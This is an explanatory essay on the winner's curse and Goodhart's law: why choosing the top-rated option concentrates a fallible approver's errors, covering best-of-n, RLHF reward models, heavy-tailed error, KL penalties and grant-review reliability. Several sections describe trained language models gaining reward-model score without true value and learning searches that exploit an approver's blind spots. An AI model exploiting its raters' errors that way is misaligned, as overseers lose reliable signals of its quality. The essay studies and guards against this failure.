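# Why strong selection concentrates on the mistakes of a human approver

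## What happens when the top-rated option is chosen

Suppose a programme officer at a foundation has 100 proposals and money for one. The officer scores each proposal for how much good the project would do and funds the one with the highest score. Even if the officer is careful and scores too high no more often than too low, the funded project will on average do less good than its score indicates. The same thing happens whenever a fallible judge rates many options and takes the top one, as when journals pick papers, employers hire, or AI companies train models on human ratings.

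The effect can be harmless, because the officer may be disappointed and still have funded the best project available. It can also be ruinous, when a search for high ratings turns up options that are rated highly mainly because the judge misjudges them. Distinguishing the two cases takes a few definitions and a little algebra.

### Ratings, true value and error

The *approver* is the person, panel or model whose rating decides which option wins. An option's *true value*, written V, is how good it is by the standard the approver ought to be applying. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, think of it as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. *Approver error*, X, is the rating minus the true value, so it is positive when the approver overrates the option. Writing U for the rating gives

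U = V + X.

A proposal worth 6 that gets an 8 has an error of +2. Errors can affect the choice only if they differ between proposals. If an officer adds one point to every proposal, the same proposal still wins.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the options themselves rather than from who rated them or when. If V and X are independent, it equals the variance of V divided by the sum of the variances of V and X. At a reliability of 1 the ratings rank the options perfectly, and at 0 they are noise. Researchers usually estimate it by having several people rate the same options, and often report it as an intraclass correlation. But if every reviewer overrates confident prose, their agreement makes this *shared error* look like a real difference between proposals, so the ratings can seem closer to true value than they are.

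*Selection strength* is how hard the approver filters by rating. In the simplest case, it is the number of options the approver compares before picking one, which is 100 for the officer. Producing n options and keeping the one with the highest rating is called *best-of-n*.

### Why the winner's rating is too high

The officer's errors average zero across all 100 proposals, but not across the winners of many such rounds, because the rating that contains the error also determines which proposal wins. *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal's introduction for people who compare charities, gives a small example. Programme A would save 350 lives and programme B 400. An evaluator who overestimates A by 100 and B by 10 sees 450 against 410, picks A, and saves 100 fewer lives than forecast. If the errors had been swapped, B would have won with a rating that was 100 too high.

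*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short general proof that does not assume normal distributions. The winner's rating is at least as high as the truly best option's rating, and its true value is no higher. So the winner's error is at least as large as the truly best option's error. Because the ratings are unbiased, the truly best option's error averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more. It averages more than zero unless the truly best option always wins.

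How much more depends on how far apart the options really are. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's starting case, in which three options all have a true value of exactly zero and the estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, and all of that is error. With four options it averages 1.03, and with ten 1.54. If the true values instead lie one standard deviation apart, the average overstatement falls to 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the right option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart the figures are 0.07 and 98%. (Those overstatements come from Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse*. A mistake in their simulation had made the published ones too small: 0.22 where the right answer was 0.54.)

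The problem is also smaller when errors rise and fall together across options. If two equally good options are each as likely to be overrated as underrated, and their errors are independent, the higher rating is an overestimate 75% of the time. If the errors are always equal, this drops to 50%, and the chosen option's rating is right on average.

### From oil leases to AI

The effect got its name, the winner's curse, from auctions. In 1971 three petroleum engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, argued that it explained why oil companies had earned such poor returns on offshore leases. A tract holds the same oil whoever buys it, but each company has to estimate how much. The company with the most optimistic estimate tends to bid highest, so winning suggests that the estimate was too high. Bidders could allow for this by bidding lower, but they mostly don't. Charness and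 Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, call systematic overbidding in such auctions one of the field's most robust findings.

Smith and Winkler showed that the same problem arises without rival bidders, when one decision-maker chooses among their own estimates, and they called this the *optimizer's curse*. Here, *winner's curse* means the general tendency of the highest-rated option to be worse than its rating, and *optimizer's curse* means the case of a single decision-maker.

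Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, explained the idea to the online community where much early discussion of AI alignment took place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of that field, then combined it with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, in *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital. Let V be what people actually value and U the measure that an AI system maximizes instead. A system that searches widely for high U will tend to land where U exceeds V, even if it has no intention of cheating, because those are among the places where U is highest. Yudkowsky expected the problem to grow with the system's power, since a more capable system searches more options. His version covers not only noise but also mistakes people made when they wrote down U, which repeated measurement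 doesn't remove.

Training can select for approval without anyone comparing a list of options. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Asking people to rate every output would be too slow, so developers usually train a *reward model* to predict human ratings and use its scores instead. Over many rounds, training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, so the finished model resembles the top-rated option from a very large set. Best-of-n is a simpler method. As *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) explains, it leaves the language model unchanged and uses the reward model only to choose among finished outputs. The number of options, n, is therefore easy to count, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that extra outputs bring diminishing returns.

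### The normal model

Suppose that in the officer's case, the proposals' true values and the rating errors are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The ratings then have variance 2, a standard deviation of about 1.41, and a reliability of 0.5.

The winner's expected rating is 1.41 times the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. There is no exact formula for that value for general n, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists it as 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100. For larger n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an approximation that works up to a hundred million draws and yields 3.24 for n = 1,000.

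| Options compared | Expected maximum | Winner's rating | of which true value | of which error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

On average, V and X each account for half of a high sum because they have the same distribution here. The officer's top-rated proposal has a rating of 3.55 and a true value of about 1.77. A perfect approver would have chosen a proposal worth 2.51.

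For other reliabilities, call the reliability r, the spread (standard deviation) of true values σ, and the expected maximum m. An option with rating U has an expected true value of r × U. The spread of the ratings is σ/√r, so the winner's expected rating is m × σ/√r. Multiplying that by r gives

expected true value of the winner = √r × m × σ.

The rest of the winner's rating, (1 − r)/√r × m × σ, is error. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) derive a more general version and note that it matches the breeder's equation, which plant and animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

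Because of the square root, the winner's true value falls proportionally less than the approver's reliability. At a reliability of 0.2, the top-rated of 100 options still has 45% of the true value that a perfect approver would have found. Meanwhile, m grows very slowly with the number of options, n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard bound, the square root of 2 ln n, and even a million options bring m only to about 4.9. For the officer, raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 would lift the winner's true value from 1.77 to 2.24. The officer would have to read roughly 800 proposals to get the same gain at the old reliability.

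Simulations and data both support the formula. titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives, so the reliability was 0.8. Over ten thousand runs, the top charity's estimate was typically about 50 lives, or 25%, too high. The formula gives 46 lives and 25%.

Hu and Tang ran a harder test, using real scores. They studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, each time producing four versions and keeping the best scorer if it beats the current one. They scored every version on 600 questions that the models had not used for selection, then split those questions into one part for picking the winner and another for measuring how good the winner really was. When the picking part had only 16 questions, the winner's real advantage over the average version was between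 1% and 51% of its apparent advantage, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and a range of question counts, the normal model's predictions of that fraction were off by 0.064 on average. They were too optimistic when the rewrites' true effects had heavy tails, with occasional catastrophic rewrites.

### Disappointed, but better off

In the table, the winner's error doubles between 10 options and 1,000, so anyone who budgets on the winner's rating will be off by more if they compared more options. But the winner's true value also doubles, so an officer who compares 1,000 proposals gets a better project despite the more misleading score. Error makes up half of the winner's rating throughout, so in this model harder selection does not shift the balance towards mistakes.

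Under the normal model, if some options really are better than others, a person who picks the top estimate can expect to be disappointed but will still do better on average than someone who selects less hard. Writers have sometimes confused this disappointment with choosing badly. *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* (2019) argues that the harder people try to get what they want by optimizing a measure, the more they do things that keep them from getting it. One reader objected that the optimizer's curse doesn't have this effect, because picking the top estimate still gives better results on average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the blog *Statistical Modeling*, also locates the curse in the overoptimistic estimate and not in the decision. In titotal's simulation, the top-rated charity was truly the best one slightly more than half the time, and usually in the top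 three when it wasn't. Arbital's entry credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with the observation that when measure and target follow a joint normal distribution with positive correlation, picking the highest measure remains the best strategy. It adds that nobody has yet written out convincingly the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse.

So fallible ratings alone are not enough to make strong selection concentrate on the approver's mistakes. The normal model assumes that every option is equally hard to judge, and the result can change without that assumption. titotal reran the simulation after replacing 15 of the 30 charities with speculative ones that were equally good on average but had rating errors four times as large. A speculative charity then got the top rating 93% of the time. Funding the best-rated of the other 15 saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the top-rated charity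 overall.

Arbital's entry gives a starker example. Five actions are each worth $10, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five each lose $20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are unbiased, but the highest of the ten is for a losing action about nine times in ten. A decision-maker who picks the top-rated action therefore loses about $17 on average, compared with $5 for choosing at random. Adding more actions of both kinds makes a losing choice more certain. Heavy-tailed error, in which extreme misjudgments are much more common than under a normal distribution, can also stop higher ratings from indicating higher value, even when the approver finds every option equally hard to judge.

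## When more selection stops helping

In the normal model, the officer always does better by comparing more proposals, even as the winning score becomes more misleading. Under other assumptions, the gains can stop or reverse.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a simple kind of selection, in which the approver keeps every option whose rating U is above a threshold. It examines how the average true value of the remaining options changes as the approver raises the threshold.

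If error is independent of true value, the answer depends mainly on the tail of the error, meaning how fast the probability of an error larger than x shrinks as x grows. A tail is heavy if it eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues proved two results:

- If the error has a heavy tail, and a sufficiently heavier one than true value has, the average true value of the selected options eventually falls back to the average of the whole pool.
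- If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential curve, as with normal or bounded errors, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options keeps rising without limit.

They call the first outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". The name is a little misleading, since the selected options are no better or worse than options picked at random.

A very high rating can come from a high true value, a large error, or a mix of the two, and the tails of their distributions determine which is most likely. In the officer's case from the normal model, a proposal rated 4 is about 55 times as likely to have a true value of 2 and an error of 2 as a true value of 0 and an error of 4, because one very large deviation is much rarer than two moderate ones. The result is different if the true values stay normal but the errors have a heavy tail, such as that of Student's t distribution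 with three degrees of freedom. A proposal rated 10 is then about 20,000 times as likely to be an average proposal with an error of 10 as a proposal worth 5 with an error of 5.

The table shows the expected true value at several ratings for this heavy-tailed error and for normal error with the same standard deviation (about 1.73).

| Rating | Options rated higher, heavy-tailed error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error | Expected true value, normal error |
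|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 22 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1 in 100 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1 in 900 | 0.41 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1 in 7,000 | 0.20 | 5.0 |

At a rating of 3, the approver with heavy-tailed errors is the better guide, because most of those errors are small. But when an officer compares 1,000 proposals, the top rating is usually above 10, and a project rated that highly is worth less on average than one rated 3.

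*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes best-of-n selection when true value has an upper limit. With normal errors, the winner's expected true value climbs towards that limit. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the pool's average. With errors whose tails shrink exponentially, an intermediate case, it levels off below the limit. Suppose good options are worth one point more than bad ones, and each extra point of error is less likely by a factor of 2.7. Then even an enormous rating raises the odds that an option is good by at most a factor of 2.7. If half the options are good, the chance that the winner is good never exceeds 73%.

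These results describe the long run, which may require a very large number of options. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 options, a decline in true value always appeared when errors followed t distributions with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, the tail is still formally heavy, but true value was still rising at 512 options.

### Penalizing a model for straying

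When developers train a language model on ratings, they usually also penalize it for moving too far from the model they started with. The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained model produces output x with probability P(x) and the starting model with probability Q(x), it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model is zero when they behave identically, and large when the trained model often produces things the starting model almost never would. If the reward model's errors are small near the starting model, staying close to it should keep them small.

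Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail completely if errors are heavy-tailed. In that case, there are always models with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, but essentially no more true value than it.

When rewards have a heavy tail, a model can earn a much higher average reward while staying close to the starting model and gaining almost no true value. Suppose the chance of an output exceeding a given reward falls with the cube of that reward, so that one output in a trillion from the starting model gets a reward above 10,000. Change the model so that it produces those outputs one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by at least about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.001 × log(1,000,000,000), or 0.02. Its average true value barely changes, because the model behaves as it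 did before 999 times out of 1,000. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 50,000, because the starting model would produce such outputs far less often than one time in a trillion.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, perhaps along with true value. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed level. A model can then raise its reward by making its rare extreme outputs more extreme, and stay within the limit by letting its other outputs get worse.

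One remedy is to cap the rewards, since bounded rewards can't have heavy tails. But this distorts training if true value itself has heavy tails. A stock-trading system with capped rewards, for example, may be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models for heavy tails, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. The small model's ratings of random strings looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's ratings of 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Starling's ratings of random strings were ambiguous. An automated search for strings that Starling would overrate found one that scored 2.24, at best, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts. Producing that string 1% of the time would require over 13 units of divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. *Tail-Aware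 Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes common open-source reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. Its test of a different penalty, based on Rényi divergence, required making the rewards heavy-tailed artificially.

This is mildly reassuring, but the tests measured ratings, while the theorems are about errors. Light-tailed ratings suggest light-tailed errors but don't guarantee them, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings. Also, if errors are independent and light-tailed, harder optimization shouldn't reduce true value, yet other researchers had already measured such a reduction with small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of true value.

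### When good options are rare

Selection can also stop helping when the approver makes no extreme errors at all. Suppose the approver only says yes or no, and accepts 99% of good options and 2% of bad ones. The 2% is the *false approval rate*. If a share g of the options is good, then

share of approvals that are mistakes = 0.02(1 − g) / (0.02(1 − g) + 0.99g).

If 100 of 1,000 options are good, an approver who accepts 99% of good options and 2% of bad ones will approve 99 good options and 18 bad ones, so about 15% of approvals are mistakes. If only one of the 1,000 is good, an approver with the same error rates will almost certainly approve it but will also approve about 20 bad ones, so about 95% of approvals are mistakes.

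More searching doesn't fix this. If one option in 1,000 is good, someone who looks at options until the approver accepts one will need about 48 tries on average and will end up with a good option about 5% of the time. That is far better than the 0.1% from picking at random, but it is the most this approver can deliver. Every approved option looks the same, so looking at 200,000 options gives the same 5% as looking at 200.

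A better approver would help, but only by approving fewer bad options. Accepting 100% of good options instead of 99% changes almost nothing, while cutting the false approval rate from 2% to 0.02% lowers the share of mistakes among approved options from 95% to about 17%. An approver who does well on ordinary submissions may therefore need to be a hundred times better at rejecting bad ones before anyone can rely on their approval for more ambitious work, where good answers are much rarer.

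### When value and error are linked

So far, an option's error has been independent of its true value. In practice the two are often linked, and the simplest link is a trade-off. Suppose an applicant has ten hours to spend on a proposal. Each hour spent on the research plan adds one point of true value, which the officer sees. Each hour spent on presentation adds no true value but makes the officer overrate the proposal by two points. A proposal with h hours spent on presentation then has a true value of 10 − h and a rating of 10 + h, so the highest-rated proposal is the one with all ten hours spent on presentation, and its true value is zero.

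Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, studied what happens to the earlier results without independence. If true value V and error X are jointly normal with mean zero, the average true value of options rated above a high threshold is approximately the threshold multiplied by

(Var V + Cov(V, X)) / (Var V + Var X + 2 Cov(V, X)).

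They consider the case in which true value varies more than error. The factor is then always positive, so harder selection helps however the two are correlated. But the formula also covers cases where error varies more, and the factor can then be negative. For example, with a variance of 1 for true value, a variance of 4 for error and a covariance of −1.2, the factor is about −0.08, so higher-rated options are slightly worse on average. This is easy to detect in a jointly normal model, because the relationship between rating and true value is the same straight line everywhere. A small random sample would show that true value falls as ratings rise.

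The failure is harder to notice when ratings work well for ordinary options and fail only at the top. In a second model from Majka and El-Mhamdi, true value averages 1 and can't go below zero, errors have a heavy tail, and the worst options tend to have the largest errors. In one version of it, average true value is roughly 0.1 for options rated above 10 and roughly 0.01 for options rated above 100. Strong selection would be merely useless if the errors were independent of true value, but here it drives true value towards the lowest possible level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless case weak Goodhart and the harmful case strong Goodhart.

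There doesn't have to be a trade-off, or even a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the approver is unbiased for every option and has only normal errors. True values follow a standard normal distribution. The approver judges very good and very bad options perfectly, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary ones, those within one standard deviation of the average. Someone who made such errors on every option would be a less accurate approver. Yet with that less accurate approver, the true value of the selected options would keep rising for ever. With the more accurate one it levels off, because nearly all extreme ratings go to ordinary options. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is actually 1, the top of the ordinary range, because better options need slightly less error to pass the threshold.)

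Ratings of right and wrong answers can go wrong in much the same way. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-rated right answer and the highest-rated wrong one. Suppose both groups have normally distributed ratings, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. With few answers, the averages matter most and a right answer tends to win. With many, the spreads matter most and a wrong answer tends to win. The changeover comes at roughly

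n* = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

If the standard deviations differ by half a point, n* is about 7 when the averages are one point apart and about 3,000 when they are two points apart. So whether this problem matters in practice can depend on fairly small differences in how well the approver separates the two groups.

Yano and colleagues had reward models score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with problems mostly from mathematics and programming. Right answers got higher ratings on average, but the ratings of wrong answers often varied more. This combination makes best-of-n improve at first and then get worse as n grows.

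### Searches that learn

Best-of-n finds the approver's errors by chance. If the approver badly overrates 2% of bad options, about 2% of the bad options in the pool will be of that kind, however many the officer reads. But once a search that learns from earlier ratings finds something the approver overrates, it can produce more of it.

This undermines the calculation in the yes/no case. Suppose again that 10% of proposals are good and that the approver accepts 2% of bad ones, so that 15% of approvals are mistakes. Suppose also that the bad proposals that get through have something in common, such as a long list of objections with confident replies. Applicants notice and start writing that way, until the approver is accepting half of the bad proposals and 82% of approvals are mistakes. The approver's judgment hasn't changed, but the 2% rate was only correct for the proposals people used to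 write.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts these failures into four kinds of "Goodhart effect", a term it uses for any case in which optimizing a measure breaks the measure's statistical relationship with the goal.

*Regressional* effects occur because selecting for a high rating also selects for error, which is unavoidable with any imperfect measure. The effect is mild in the normal model, where it is the winner's curse, and severe when the error is independent and heavy-tailed. The yes/no case is also regressional, since good options can be scarce without any change in the approver.

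*Extremal* effects occur when the relationship between measure and goal differs at the extremes from the one observed in ordinary cases. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for. An approver has the same problem if their ratings are informative for most options but misleading for the highest-rated ones.

*Causal* effects occur when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, in a way that doesn't advance the goal. A teacher who drills pupils in test technique raises their scores without teaching them much else. If the officer ran workshops on proposal writing, the scores would rise in the same way.

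*Adversarial* effects involve another person with their own aims. One example is the applicant who spends all ten hours on presentation. In another, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, though Manheim and Garrabrant treat this story as possibly untrue.

A search that learns can produce any of these effects. This doesn't require any intent to cheat, as Yudkowsky pointed out, but an agent with its own reasons to exploit the approver's errors may find them faster. In either case, error rates measured on a random sample of old options may be a poor guide to how often the approver will misjudge the options the search produces later.

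### Finding the turning point

For best-of-n, where the source of options stays fixed, it is possible to say quite precisely how true value changes with selection strength. The method only chooses the top-rated option, so the ratings matter only through the order they put options in. Let Q(u) be the average true value of options at rating percentile u, so that Q(0.99) is the average true value of options rated higher than 99% of the others. The winner's expected true value is then a weighted average of Q, with weights that move towards the top as n grows:

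V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

With 64 options, about half of all winners come from roughly the top 1% of ratings. An approver can therefore appear very accurate on average and still choose poorly in best-of-n selection.

Extending earlier work, Gui and colleagues proved that V(n) can't change direction more often than Q does as n increases. If Q rises throughout, so that higher-rated options are always better on average, adding options never lowers V(n). If Q rises to a peak and then falls, V(n) either has a single peak or falls from the start. If Q falls and then rises, best-of-n may get worse before it gets better.

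A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes a peak easy to see. A model produces three outputs:

| Output | How often | True value | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The rating tracks true value fairly well across ordinary outputs. A random output has an expected true value of 0.743. Best-of-n raises this to 0.844 with four outputs, because A usually beats B and C rarely turns up. Then it falls. With 19 outputs it is lower than for a random pick, and with 100 it is about 0.47, because C is nearly always in the pool.

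Best-of-n can eventually backfire, as in these examples, but it doesn't have to. The theorem limits how often true value can change direction, but doesn't imply that it ever will. With independent normal errors, true value never falls. True value turns at most once if Q does, but a mixture of easy and hard questions, each with its own peak, can produce several turning points. The theorem also assumes that true value is bounded and that the options are independent draws from a source that doesn't change, so it doesn't cover a search that learns.

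When Q has a single peak, the approver can stop as soon as one more option fails to improve expected true value, because no further option will help. To apply this rule, someone has to establish the true value of a sample of options, for example by running programs against tests. They can then use that one pool of rated and checked options to calculate V(n) for every n up to the size of the pool.

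Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by rating was no worse than average. The six exceptions were all in programming. One reward model did best with two answers and was 5.9 percentage points less accurate with 32. Three others did best with a single answer, so any selection made the results worse, and they lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points by 32. In the six exceptions, using half of the data to set a limit on the number of answers improved accuracy on the other half by about nine points on average. Declines were uncommon in this range, but they were large enough to be worth checking for.

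Such a check can't rule out trouble with larger pools. If the approver's worst mistakes are in the top 0.1% of ratings, they will rarely appear until the pool has hundreds of answers, so results from pools of 32 are weak evidence about pools of 1,000.

Checking true value can also be difficult or impossible. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs only the ratings. It fits two overlapping normal curves to them, assumes that the higher-scoring group contains the right answers, and stops at the estimated n* if the lower-scoring group has the wider spread. In their tests with one reward model that was especially prone to declines, the rule improved accuracy only on the problems where best-of-n got worse with more answers. An approver who consistently prefers a certain kind of wrong answer would mislead this rule too, because it assumes that the higher-scoring group is right.

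Another approach is to change how the winner is chosen. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) presents a version of best-of-n that favours high ratings but limits how far the choice can stray from what the model would normally produce, on the grounds that the reward model is more likely to misjudge unusual outputs. This version's performance provably doesn't fall as n grows.

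## Grant panels: how well reviewers can tell the best applications apart

The benefit of strong selection depends on how large an approver's errors are and whether the highest-rated options are still the best ones. Research funders have unusually good data on both. Several reviewers score the same application, so researchers can measure how much the scores differ. The winners later publish papers, which provide a rough check on whether the panel chose well.

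### How much reviewers agree

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed 89,284 of them. Most of the reviews they left out were of applications that lacked two reviews of the same type. Reviewers scored each application from 1 to 7. The table gives the reliability of one reviewer's score, the reliability of the average score, and the number of reviewers needed to raise the average's reliability to 0.75, which researchers conventionally call good.

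| Funder | Reviews per application | Reliability, one reviewer | Reliability, average | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 4.7 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council of Norway | 3.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |

So the applications themselves account for less than a third of the variation in individual scores. Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability

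k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Setting it equal to 0.75 gives k = 3(1 − r)/r. Hesselberg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which one reviewer's reliability ranged from 0.17 to 0.37, so those funders would have needed 6 to 15 reviewers per application.

Few funders could afford that, but they may not need to. In the normal model, the winner's true value is proportional to the square root of reliability. A panel with a reliability of 0.50 therefore gets 71% of what a perfect approver would get, and one with a reliability of 0.75 gets 87%. The Research Council of Norway would have to triple its reviewers to go from 71% to 87%. Both percentages are best cases, because errors that reviewers share make measured reliability too high.

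### Three kinds of noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021) divides unwanted variation in judgments into three kinds. *Level noise* comes from some reviewers being harsher than others on everything. *Pattern noise* comes from how a particular reviewer reacts to a particular application, as when someone is hard on quantitative work but lenient on interview studies. *Occasion noise* is the difference between the scores the same reviewer would give the same application on different days.

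Each kind of noise has a different remedy. Level noise does no harm if every reviewer reads every application, and otherwise a funder can remove it by rescaling each reviewer's scores. Asking the same reviewer to score an application again reduces only occasion noise, and reducing pattern noise requires more reviewers.

Level noise seems to be the smallest problem in the Norwegian data. Hesselberg and colleagues measured disagreement as the distance between a reviewer's score and the application's average, which was typically 0.57 points. Stable differences between reviewers explained only 3.1% of the variation in that distance. Another 24.1% came from some applications dividing reviewers more than others, and 55.2% was left unexplained. (Most of the rest came from the Kavli Trust, which had only 12 reviewers.)

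These percentages describe variation in disagreement, not in the scores themselves, so they don't directly show how much harshness and leniency matter. But when Hesselberg and colleagues rescaled every reviewer's scores to remove differences in harshness and leniency, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, randomly chose some of 42 reviewers at the Foundation Dam to receive reports comparing their scoring with the committee's. Their scores agreed no better afterwards than those of reviewers who got only general information, perhaps because harshness and leniency caused little of the disagreement.

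Choosing more expert reviewers doesn't obviously help either. In the Norwegian data, specialists disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest specialists may notice more issues that informed people disagree on, or may get the most complicated applications.

Funders rarely ask anyone to score the same application twice, so their records can't be used to separate pattern noise from occasion noise. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, Schmaling and Gallo (2024) had 83 experienced reviewers score short summaries of invented applications twice, two weeks apart. All the reviewers read the same summary of an outstanding project. About 61% of the variation in its overall scores came from lasting differences between reviewers, and the remaining 39% was occasion noise. For three summaries that mentioned weaknesses, the lasting share was 62%,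 53% and zero. Those three figures each come from only 26 to 30 people, so the zero may be a fluke. The second questionnaire also replaced numbers with words such as "outstanding", which may have added some inconsistency. Even so, a reviewer's score for the same text seems to vary quite a lot from one occasion to another.

### Why agreement looks worse among good applications

Elizabeth Pier and a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported the most pessimistic result in 2018, after an experiment with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They estimated the reviewers' reliability at zero. A team member told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that reviewers were individually consistent but differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses in an application into a score. But most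 reviewers had scored only two applications, so the Norwegian records are better evidence about individual habits.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, objected that all 25 applications had won funding, either immediately or after revision. They put the sample in roughly the top 18% of applications. Reliability depends on how much the applications differ as well as on how accurate the reviewers are. Removing the weaker applications leaves a more similar set but barely changes how much reviewers disagree about each one, so reliability falls even though the reviewers are no worse. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. It also explains why, in the Norwegian data, the Foundation Dam had the lowest reliability despite having the smallest disagreements. Its scores were the most bunched together, so even small disagreements were large compared with the differences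 between applications.

Erosheva and colleagues then looked at 2,076 NIH applications of all qualities. Reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. For 72 applications handled by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, the figures were 0.37 and 0.64. When the researchers kept only the best-scored 70% or so of either set, the estimated reliability of one reviewer fell to zero.

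This shows that an estimate of zero can come from reviewers who agree fairly well overall. But Erosheva and colleagues exaggerated the effect by using the same scores to pick the top applications and to measure agreement on them. Picking applications this way forces their average scores close together but leaves the scores for each application as spread out as before. In the normal model with a reliability of 0.34 and three reviewers, their method estimates a reliability of zero for the top 55% of applications. New reviewers reading those applications would still have a reliability of about 0.25.

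Pier's team did use new reviewers. For the top 18% of applications, as ranked by the average score of three NIH reviewers, the model predicts a reliability of about 0.21. The team's 95% confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.14. The prediction would fall to 0.14 only if the panels that originally picked the applications had a reliability of about 0.86, far higher than anyone has measured. This is only a rough test because real scores aren't normally distributed, but range restriction probably explains only part of the zero result.

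A two-stage competition shows a similar drop. In *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications*, the reliability of ratings fell from 0.54 in the first stage to 0.25 in the second, which about a third of the applicants reached. Rankings were more reliable than ratings in both stages, at 0.59 and 0.38.

Range restriction is a good reason not to call reviewers incompetent, but the funder still has to choose among the good applications. How much it loses by choosing badly depends on how much those applications really differ. In the model, the true values of the top 18% are still spread about 72% as widely as those of the whole pool, so a funder that can't tell them apart loses a good deal of value.

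### Agreement near the funding line

Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, studied 725 biomedical applications, each scored by two reviewers from 1 (best) to 5. For the analysis, they counted an application as fundable if its average score was below 2.0, and about 15% met this cutoff. The two reviewers agreed on fundability for 81–82% of the applications that missed the cutoff, but for only 33–35% of those that met it. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often than pairs with less.

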